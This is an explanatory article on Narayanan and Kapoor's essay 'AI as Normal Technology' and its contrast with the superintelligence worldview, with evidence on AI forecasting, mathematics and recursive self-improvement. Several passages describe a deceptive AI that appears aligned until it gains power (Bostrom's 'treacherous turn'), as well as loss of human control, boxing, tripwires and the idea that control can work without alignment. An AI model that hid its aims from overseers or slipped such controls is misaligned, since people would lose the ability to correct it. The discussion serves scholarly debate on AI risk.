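# The "superintelligence worldview" in Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology"

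## The rival view as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it

The "superintelligence worldview" is what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a set of beliefs about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). They describe and reject these beliefs in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 14 April 2025. In their account, people who hold the worldview see AI as something like a separate species that will act for itself and may escape human control, so they favour drastic policies to contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the worldview "the superintelligence view". Some writers on AI risk say the description does not fit them.

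The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers usually place it beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is sometimes defined as a single system able to do every economically valuable task. Bostrom recounts in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

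Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University, and Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there when the essay appeared. In 2024 they published *AI Snake Oil*, a book about what AI can and cannot do. They wrote the essay for a Knight Institute symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. About two weeks before it came out, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Many readers treated the two texts as opposite ends of one debate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the timing was a coincidence because the symposium had set their publication date. They cite older writing when they describe the rival view.

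### What "normal" means

The statement that AI is normal technology is a description, a prediction and a prescription. As a description, it means that AI today is a tool. As a prediction, it means that the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it. They expect the delay because developers first have to turn new methods into products, and the products then have to spread into actual use. This spread, called diffusion, requires changes in habits, organisations and law. They compare it to electricity. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, until owners rebuilt the factories around the production line. As a prescription, the statement means that people can and should keep control of AI, and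 that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs.

"Normal" technologies in this sense include major ones such as electricity and the internet. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "Normal" to signal their opposition to the "exceptionalism" they see in the superintelligence worldview. They accept that capability, meaning what an AI system can do when given a task, will probably keep rising indefinitely, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI. They disagree with the superintelligence worldview about what follows from rising capability.

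### The description, piece by piece

Narayanan and Kapoor never set out the rival view in one place. Across their long essay, they attribute some claims to it directly and leave others to be inferred from what they reject.

In their opening lines, Narayanan and Kapoor state that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both tend to treat it like a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. They present two related beliefs only by contrast with their own approach. They write that their approach rejects the notion of AI as an agent in determining its future, and that it leads to different conclusions than viewing AI as humanlike does. They name nobody who holds either belief.

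Narayanan and Kapoor present the belief about intelligence as "a popular argument". In this argument, species fall along a single scale of intelligence, with humans partway up, and AI will rise unfathomably far above them. It would do so through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent.

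Narayanan and Kapoor are most explicit about safety. In their two-step causal chain, rising capability gives AI systems more power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and power then leads to a loss of human control. They write that the superintelligence view is pessimistic about blocking the first step. It therefore concentrates on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, so that even a very powerful system would do no harm. They call their own position "precisely the opposite". They rely on control, meaning limits and checks that work even if the system is not aligned, such as audits and the security rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

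Narayanan and Kapoor write that, in the superintelligence view, a system that only appears aligned is a "ticking time bomb". It will easily defeat every test of its real aims and wait until it has enough power to act on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that, on this view, defence against superintelligence requires humanity to unite as if against a common enemy, which means concentrating power and putting AI under central control. This attribution is looser than the earlier ones, because they infer what the view requires and quote no one who holds it. The main instrument would be nonproliferation, which means policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and limit harm from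 AI.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "the AI safety community" relies heavily on numerical estimates of the probability of catastrophe. To compare policies with this method, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so an outcome with value *U* and a 10% chance of happening counts as 0.1 × *U*. One then adds up these terms for each policy and picks the policy with the best total. Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI catastrophe has neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model from which to calculate such a probability. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that its true size may be zero and research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the question.

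In different passages, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute these beliefs to "visions" of the future, a popular argument, the superintelligence view by name, and the AI safety community. Each attribution may be true of somebody, but they do not show that any one person accepts all the beliefs. The case for treating the beliefs as a single position rests on what Narayanan and Kapoor say about worldviews.

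### Why they call it a worldview

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools (ways of finding things out), predictions and possibly values, which reinforce one another. Their own worldview assumes that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for established patterns of diffusion to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. That assumption affects how they interpret evidence. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, which many people took as proof of record-breaking adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the same survey's estimate that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They also put less emphasis on probability forecasts as an epistemic tool, and prefer to separate progress in AI methods from progress in applications and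 from diffusion.

The account explains much of how the debate has gone. When the "AI 2027" authors ask what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it will look much like 2025. The questioners then press them about 2035 or 2045 and regard the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the other worldview. They gave a similar reason for not responding point by point to a long critique by Scott Alexander, a blogger and "AI 2027" co-author. They said that he mostly talked past them and that they would probably talk past him in turn. They may well be right, but the reason is also convenient, because it could be used to put aside any objection that starts from different premises.

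It is also unclear how closely the beliefs within a worldview depend on one another. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that anyone who mixes the two worldviews risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Later in the guide, however, they say that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy but fears losing control of it would then hold a consistent position that belongs to neither worldview.

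Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the superintelligence view has become so dominant in AI discourse that people steeped in it may not notice that another coherent view exists. They don't measure this dominance, but they describe the AI safety coalition as long established and say its opponents came together only in 2024, largely during the fight over a California AI safety bill. They believe, though, that many people hold some version of the normal technology view without spelling it out. Their claim is therefore about who sets the terms of public argument more than about what most people think.

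Later events partly support this claim. By September 2025, three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* had discussed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in depth within a month, so their alternative was not invisible. A year later, Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public and policy debate, and estimated that this happens at least once a year, which describes recurring surges more than steady dominance. Sinha was responding to a speech in which President Trump urged the United Nations to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump was talking about winning a race, so the term has evidently spread beyond people who hold the worldview.

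### What Bostrom and OpenAI wrote

The essay's first footnote lists four works. One is a study of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. The other three, which make the case about superintelligence themselves, are a paper and a book by Bostrom and a post by the leaders of OpenAI.

If "humanlike" refers to motives, the contrast does not fit Bostrom. Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, opens with a section titled "Avoiding anthropomorphism". He argues that all human minds form a tight cluster in the space of possible minds, where even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An AI's motives could be less like ours than a space alien's, because the alien would have evolved and might care about food, injury, offspring or its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of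 sand on Boracay, and Bostrom thinks such a system would be easier to build than one with human values.

He condenses this into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He derives the danger from a second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Here too Bostrom warns against anthropomorphism. He objects to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's term "drives" for these intermediate goals because it suggests a psychological tug. Nobody has a "drive" to file a tax return, though filing one serves many of a person's ends. Bostrom repeats the warning in the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*.

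Part of the contrast between tools and humanlike systems holds up. Bostrom describes AI as an agent that has its own goals and is skilled at planning how to reach them, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny this when they call AI a tool. In their discussion of misuse, they explain a "humanlike system" as one to which people can defer safety decisions. On that reading, they object to treating AI as an independent decision-maker, which does address Bostrom's position, though "humanlike" is a poor word for it. Later writers in the same tradition also reject the choice between person and tool. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AIs that work neither like humans nor like runaway lawnmowers, and uses the phrase "a new kind of entity".

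The phrase "akin to a separate species" is much more accurate. The summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, likewise calls such a system effectively "a new kind of life". The species comparison applies to who would hold power over whom, but not to what the machines would be like, since Bostrom suggests in the 2012 paper that a population of advanced software agents might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate individuals.

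Bostrom also places intelligence on a single scale. He pictures progress as a train that will probably rush straight through "Humanville Station" on its way to superhuman intelligence. In a line listed in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he says the minds of a dumb and a clever person are "nearly indistinguishable" in a less parochial view. Elsewhere he complicates this scale by describing separate forms of superintelligence that excel at different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of one chapter of the book, lists forms based on speed, many minds working together, and better quality of thought.

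Narayanan and Kapoor's description reflects Bostrom's emphasis on safety but omits some of the measures he discusses. Bostrom does describe a deceptive system that waits before changing its behaviour, and in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book, he calls this change the "treacherous turn". But the book also covers controls such as boxing (confining an AI) and tripwires, though Bostrom regards them as temporary aids. Both he and Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new trading curbs that followed. Bostrom focuses on the automatic circuit breaker that halted trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied, and concludes that some safety mechanisms have to be in place beforehand and run without human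 supervision. He adds that the threat from superintelligence is fundamentally different.

Probabilities matter less in these texts than Narayanan and Kapoor's description suggests. Bostrom reports expert surveys whose combined median gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, but he warns readers not to make much of them because the samples were small and the opinions unreliable. He does think the danger would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were moderately small, which is similar to the reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. The OpenAI post contains no probability of catastrophe.

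That post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), is the best match for the charge of centralised control. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever write that superintelligence will need "special treatment". They suggest that governments might merge the leading efforts into one project, or that developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. They also expect the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect, audit and restrict any project above a certain threshold. But they want companies and open-source projects below the threshold to work without licences or audits. They judge the risks of the AI of 2023 to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, and think society's likely ways of handling them are appropriate, which is not far from the normal technology view. They reserve the exceptional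 measures for future systems, and even for those they argue against trying to stop development, because that would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

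## Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". If the idea is incoherent, nobody could say whether a given machine fits it. Evidence about what AI can do is therefore relevant only to the charge of impossibility, which is that people can describe superintelligence clearly but will never build it.

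### From intelligence to power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the popular picture of species arranged along a single line of intelligence. They argue that intelligence has no clear definition, especially as a comparison between species, and that nobody can measure it on one scale. They also argue that power over one's environment, not intelligence, is what matters for AI's effects. Human power has grown enormously while human biology has barely changed, because people gained knowledge, tools and technology. In a sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with humans before technology. They see AI as another such tool and conclude that, by any useful definition of intelligence, people who have AI to help them are at least as intelligent as the AI.

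*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, answers the point about scales by citing a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). The parody, dated 1 April, offers seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The reply adds its own examples. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is neither clearly larger nor clearly smaller than a person. If size means weight, a hot air balloon might have negative size. A person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the person or the train alone. Yet everyone can confidently say that a jumbo jet is larger than a human.

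The group thinks intelligence works the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could make good predictions about Mozart or the shrew without knowing that.

This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence. A jumbo jet exceeds a person in length, height, mass and volume, so it is bigger by any of these measures. In the same way, "superintelligence" has a clear meaning if it refers to a machine that outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. Bostrom defines it this way, and his definition does not need a scale that runs from mice to humans. However, the parody does not show that anyone can build such a machine, and today's AI is still uneven in its abilities. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes AI forecasting agents that reason like skilled forecasters but cannot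 always read web pages that people can.

The parody also barely addresses power, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the more important point. They are right that technology explains most of the difference between ancient and modern humans. But a tree shrew with access to every human tool would gain almost no power from them, so intelligence still helps explain who can turn tools into power. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying this when they write that human intelligence is special because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own.

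### AI compared with people using AI

Their conclusion about people using AI is hard to refute, because people can always copy the AI's answers. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A person who can see its answers might do any of the following.

| What the person does | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the AI and works alone | 70 |
| Accepts every answer from the AI | 90 |
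| Reverses 10 of its answers, 8 of which were wrong | 96 |
| Reverses 10 of its answers, 2 of which were wrong | 84 |

Good judgement raises the score to 90 + 8 − 2 = 96, and poor judgement lowers it to 90 + 2 − 8 = 84, so real teams can do worse than their AI. But a team that is free to defer to the AI on every answer can always score 90, so its best possible score is at least as high as the AI's. If the AI instead gets all 100 answers right, the team's best policy is to accept every answer, and it also scores 100. The AI still does no better than people using it, although the people now contribute nothing.

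Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, the human in a team of human and AI "can hardly do better than simply deferring". The same reasoning would apply to a superintelligence. If the word means an AI that outperforms people who can use that same AI, superintelligence is impossible by definition. If it means an AI that outperforms people who don't have it, the idea is coherent, and only evidence can settle whether such a system will exist. Comparing an AI with the people who use it also assumes that it works for them, which writers on loss of control doubt.

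To find out whether people still add anything to what AI can do, researchers have to compare people working with AI to AI alone. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. There is less evidence that adding people improves on AI alone. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), studies typically fail to find that people and AI together beat the better of the two alone.

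*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports one such failure, from a tournament in predicting how new ventures would fare. The researchers combined the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined ranking correlated at 0.67 with the real outcomes, where 1 would be a perfect match, which was no better than the model alone. However, the researchers merged finished predictions, and people might add more if they worked with an AI while forming their judgements.

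### A prediction that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will be able to far outperform people in only a few real-world cognitive tasks, a claim that does not depend on definitions. Chess is one such task because it rewards fast calculation, and people calculate slowly. They argue that most tasks do not need such speed, and that when one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. In many other tasks, chance causes some error that no forecaster or planner can avoid. They call this "irreducible error" and believe that human performance is already close to that limit.

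They name two such tasks. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the prediction is imprecise because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70% likely do not happen about 70% of the time.

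The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why that limit should be at the human level. Human records keep falling as populations grow and methods improve. In its view, someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits, someone in 2010 at individual "superforecasters", the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and someone in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. The group adds that evolution on the African savanna did not select people for accuracy in forecasting contests. It concedes in a footnote that the limit for forecasting could be "exactly where we are now".

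Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that the point about evolution misses their argument, because they reject a biological conception of human ability. They don't claim that evolution equipped people to predict elections. People become better forecasters through training, data and tools, including AI, and the irreducible error itself falls when, for example, polling improves. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, benefits little from huge amounts of computation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can achieve almost all the accuracy possible.

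This deals with the evolutionary argument but not with the history of broken records, which also came from better methods and tools. It also makes the prediction harder to test, because if the human side may use ever better AI, it can defer to that AI and never lose. The essay's phrase "simple automated tools" gives a fairer test.

### AI against expert forecasters

When the essay appeared, AI was clearly behind. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

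100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03. On yes-or-no questions, that is like giving 49% to an outcome to which the Pros gave 60%.

The gap has since almost vanished. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots averaged −1.25 in the spring of 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer score is like giving an event a 59.8% chance where the Pros gave it 60%. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in most tournaments. Individual Pros did better than the team score suggests, and four of the ten beat every bot.

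The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. By September, an AI had won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Luck plays a large part with so few questions, and de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

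ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters using the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI system, defines this score as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better. The report described its system as indistinguishable from superforecasters, and the benchmark's own leaderboard showed the same result later. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters still led the best language models by 0.017 points, about a year of AI progress, and the institute expected parity around November 2026.

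AI systems reached parity with superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events.

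However, the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares an improving AI with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term or built from datasets, where AI has an advantage in looking up figures.

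The market questions have a separate problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none reliably beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A forecaster who copied the price would do equally well, so the result is little evidence of where the limit is, though Narayanan and Kapoor could take it as a sign that both are near the same one.

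The evidence up to December 2026 is compatible with the prediction. AI has caught up with trained teams but has not clearly passed them. The Metaculus tournaments are the better test because the human forecasts are new, but their questions cover business, sport and technology as well as geopolitics. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July, Scott Alexander judged the bots very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better in everything else. He quotes the prediction and says he has never found a decisive refutation of it. If AI plateaus at the level of the best humans, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If it keeps improving, other skills may follow, and he expects a decisive answer within two years. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to show whether the bots are still gaining.

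Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction is more doubtful than the prediction itself. They say speed gives AI no decisive advantage in forecasting. De Neufville calls speed its "main—and enormous—advantage", because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One agent interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single cup question. De Neufville used to think human judgement would keep people ahead, but now suspects that people often rely on judgement because full analysis would take too long.

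Speed also matters for power, even when accuracy is equal. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander attributes this to the AI's ability to bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find and analyse one. The founder did not expect to repeat the feat, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing with it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits of this kind, which lie outside the AI system and would not be removed by better forecasting.

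### Persuasion at a cost

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experiments often ask people to give up very little. They cite the study "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities", in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any persuasion. Neither result shows whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The study does not claim to show this and says that it only measured what the models could do.

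A fair test would need skilled human persuaders for comparison and participants who stand to lose something they value. Ethical rules limit how much researchers can let participants lose, so experiments will probably never reach the stakes that matter most for safety.

The idea of irreducible error also fits persuasion less well than forecasting. Chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, but a persuader is limited by the other person's resistance, and nobody has shown that the best human persuaders have overcome as much of it as possible. The AI Futures Project similarly asks whether someone who had only ever seen their own village could have predicted persuaders like Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their prediction might need to allow for minor human weaknesses, including limited patience. An AI could keep up conversations with thousands of people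 at once for weeks. If it succeeded because it never tired, Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the result as an exception, but that would not make the people it persuaded any better off.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has much less room for irreducible error. A proof is right or wrong, others can check it, and finding one may take long chains of exact reasoning. Mathematics is therefore more like chess than like forecasting elections, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, human limits should matter more in it. By 2026, AI systems were solving important open problems that people had not managed to solve. These results also helped change de Neufville's mind about forecasting, because he had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge.

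In the middle of the year, AI working alone was not yet reliable at this level. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten problems right in the June round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the October round, which used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The project gave newer systems one attempt at each problem, and about thirty experts graded the answers without knowing who wrote them. Because people had already solved every problem, this kind of test can show AI catching up with mathematicians, but not solving problems they couldn't.

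The most famous result of the year was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, posted it in November 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that the proof extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and that a proof of this broader statement by humans alone was announced on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly count the Anthropic proof as the work of a person using AI. But as in the example of the 100 questions, that description would be true whether the mathematician supplied the decisive ideas or mainly accepted Claude's.

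## Whether highly capable AI would escape human control

An AI system might escape human control without being superintelligent. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain in which capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control, and they write that it does not matter to this worry whether the capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. They expect capability to keep rising, so they think people can prevent a loss of control only by stopping capability from leading to power or power from leading to loss of control.

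Suppose a bank has an AI that can plan complicated payments. The bank could let the AI propose payments but give it no way to send them, which keeps the AI's capability from giving it power over the accounts. Or it could give the AI full access and rely on alignment to keep it from trying to misuse the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the first approach and say their rivals rely on the second. The second approach is risky for now, since both sides agreed in a 2025 joint statement that nobody has solved alignment.

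Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to doubt the first approach. If AI systems can keep designing better successors, they may outgrow limits that people set for weaker systems.

### Bottlenecks outside the AI system

The essay gives self-improvement only a few sentences. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that it might speed up AI methods without limit, but they think a gradual increase in automated research is more likely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why they are not concerned. They argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design cannot remove them. These obstacles include regulation, slow diffusion and the need to run experiments on people.

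Narayanan (2026) used medicine as an example in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. People expect a superintelligence to cure cancer, but clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and the bottleneck is four years of trials that AI cannot shorten. If AI does the rest of the work *s* times as fast, development takes 4 + 6/*s* years.

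| Speed of the other 60% of the work | Years per drug | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 1 |
| 2 times as fast | 7 | 1.43 |
| 10 times as fast | 4.6 | 2.17 |
| 100 times as fast | 4.06 | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 2.5 |

If AI cannot speed up the steps that take up 40% of a process's time, the whole process can become at most 2.5 times faster, no matter how much AI speeds up the rest. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

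The law limits how fast AI can progress, but not how far. If a lab needs twelve months to build each generation of AI and 40% of that time is fixed, self-improvement can never cut the time below 4.8 months. In ten years, the lab could still build up to 25 generations instead of ten. Bottlenecks of this size would delay superintelligence but not rule it out.

Drug trials delay cures without slowing AI research. The AI Futures Project makes this point about AI labs, which it counts among the three adopters that matter most, along with governments and armed forces. Labs face little regulation, know how to use AI, and already apply their newest models to their own work. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that using advanced AI to speed up AI research may be the most significant thing about it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but a lab that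 hands its research to AI agents has already deployed them.

The AI Futures Project also argues that capable AI could loosen the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor place outside the system. "AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as an example of slow learning, because safety limited how quickly companies could gather experience on the road, and development took over two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, and attributes the delay to the amount of data the AI needed. The comparison is a little unfair, since teenagers have had many years to learn how the physical world works. But a system that learns more from each mile needs fewer miles, so better technical design can weaken at least one of these bottlenecks. Others are harder to weaken, since doctors must wait five years to learn how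 many patients survive that long, however well a system is designed.

The AI Futures Project also says that labs with a superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. If AI reduced the four years of trials in the example to one, the greatest possible gain would rise from 2.5-fold to tenfold. This may describe what happens after superintelligence arrives, but it cannot explain how AI becomes superintelligent, because a superintelligence has to exist before it can remove these delays.

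Research itself may also have bottlenecks. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas gain attention less easily in fields that publish more papers. AI could make this worse if researchers use the same few models and come up with similar ideas. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research might stagnate in this way but sees no sign of it so far.

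In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. The concession is sensible, but it fits poorly with the main text, where they say their framework holds even if AI improves itself. If the bottlenecks really are external, self-improvement should make little difference. The footnote makes most sense as an admission that they may have misjudged where the bottlenecks are.

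### Fast growth without a jump

The essay contrasts a gradual increase in automation with "a singular, discontinuous moment", which may lead readers to assume that the rival forecast contains such a moment. The AI Futures Project objects that "there are no discontinuities in our model" and agrees that AI's role in research will grow gradually. Its curves are exponential or steeper, but they have no jumps. A quantity that doubles every year grows by only about 6% a month, yet after ten years it is roughly 1,000 times as large. The group compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away.

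The complaint is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper concern is whether people and institutions will have time to adapt, and progress can be smooth but still too fast for that. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast AI will progress, although the essay presents this as a disagreement about whether progress will be smooth.

Narayanan repeated this wording in his keynote, saying that the normal technology framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that self-improvement might cause. If the AI Futures Project is right, nobody will be able to identify such a moment, and anyone who waits for it before changing course will wait too long.

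In the same talk, Narayanan distinguished between recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of them implies any of the others. A company that announced self-improvement might mean only that its model had generated many small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the routine tuning of a model's settings. Or the company might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He takes the first possibility seriously for the near future. He thinks the second is a long way off, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, and nobody knows how to check creativity.

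### What METR found in November 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, using data that the company does not publish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the main conclusions of METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work on research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

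Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what this means for Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI alone had doubled the pace, at most half of the research process could be work that AI cannot speed up. That limit would be 77% at the low end of METR's range and a third at the high end. The share that AI cannot speed up could be 40% under the central estimate, in which case the acceleration would soon level off. It could also be almost nothing, in which case the acceleration could continue for a long time.

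Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies intelligence explosions, reached a similar conclusion without this calculation. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that a twofold gain rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but not a shortage of computing power for experiments, which might slow progress a little later. He now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than before, but he considers an intelligence explosion after that "far from inevitable".

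Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster, and METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the material. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore had a reason to welcome the news that its progress had doubled.

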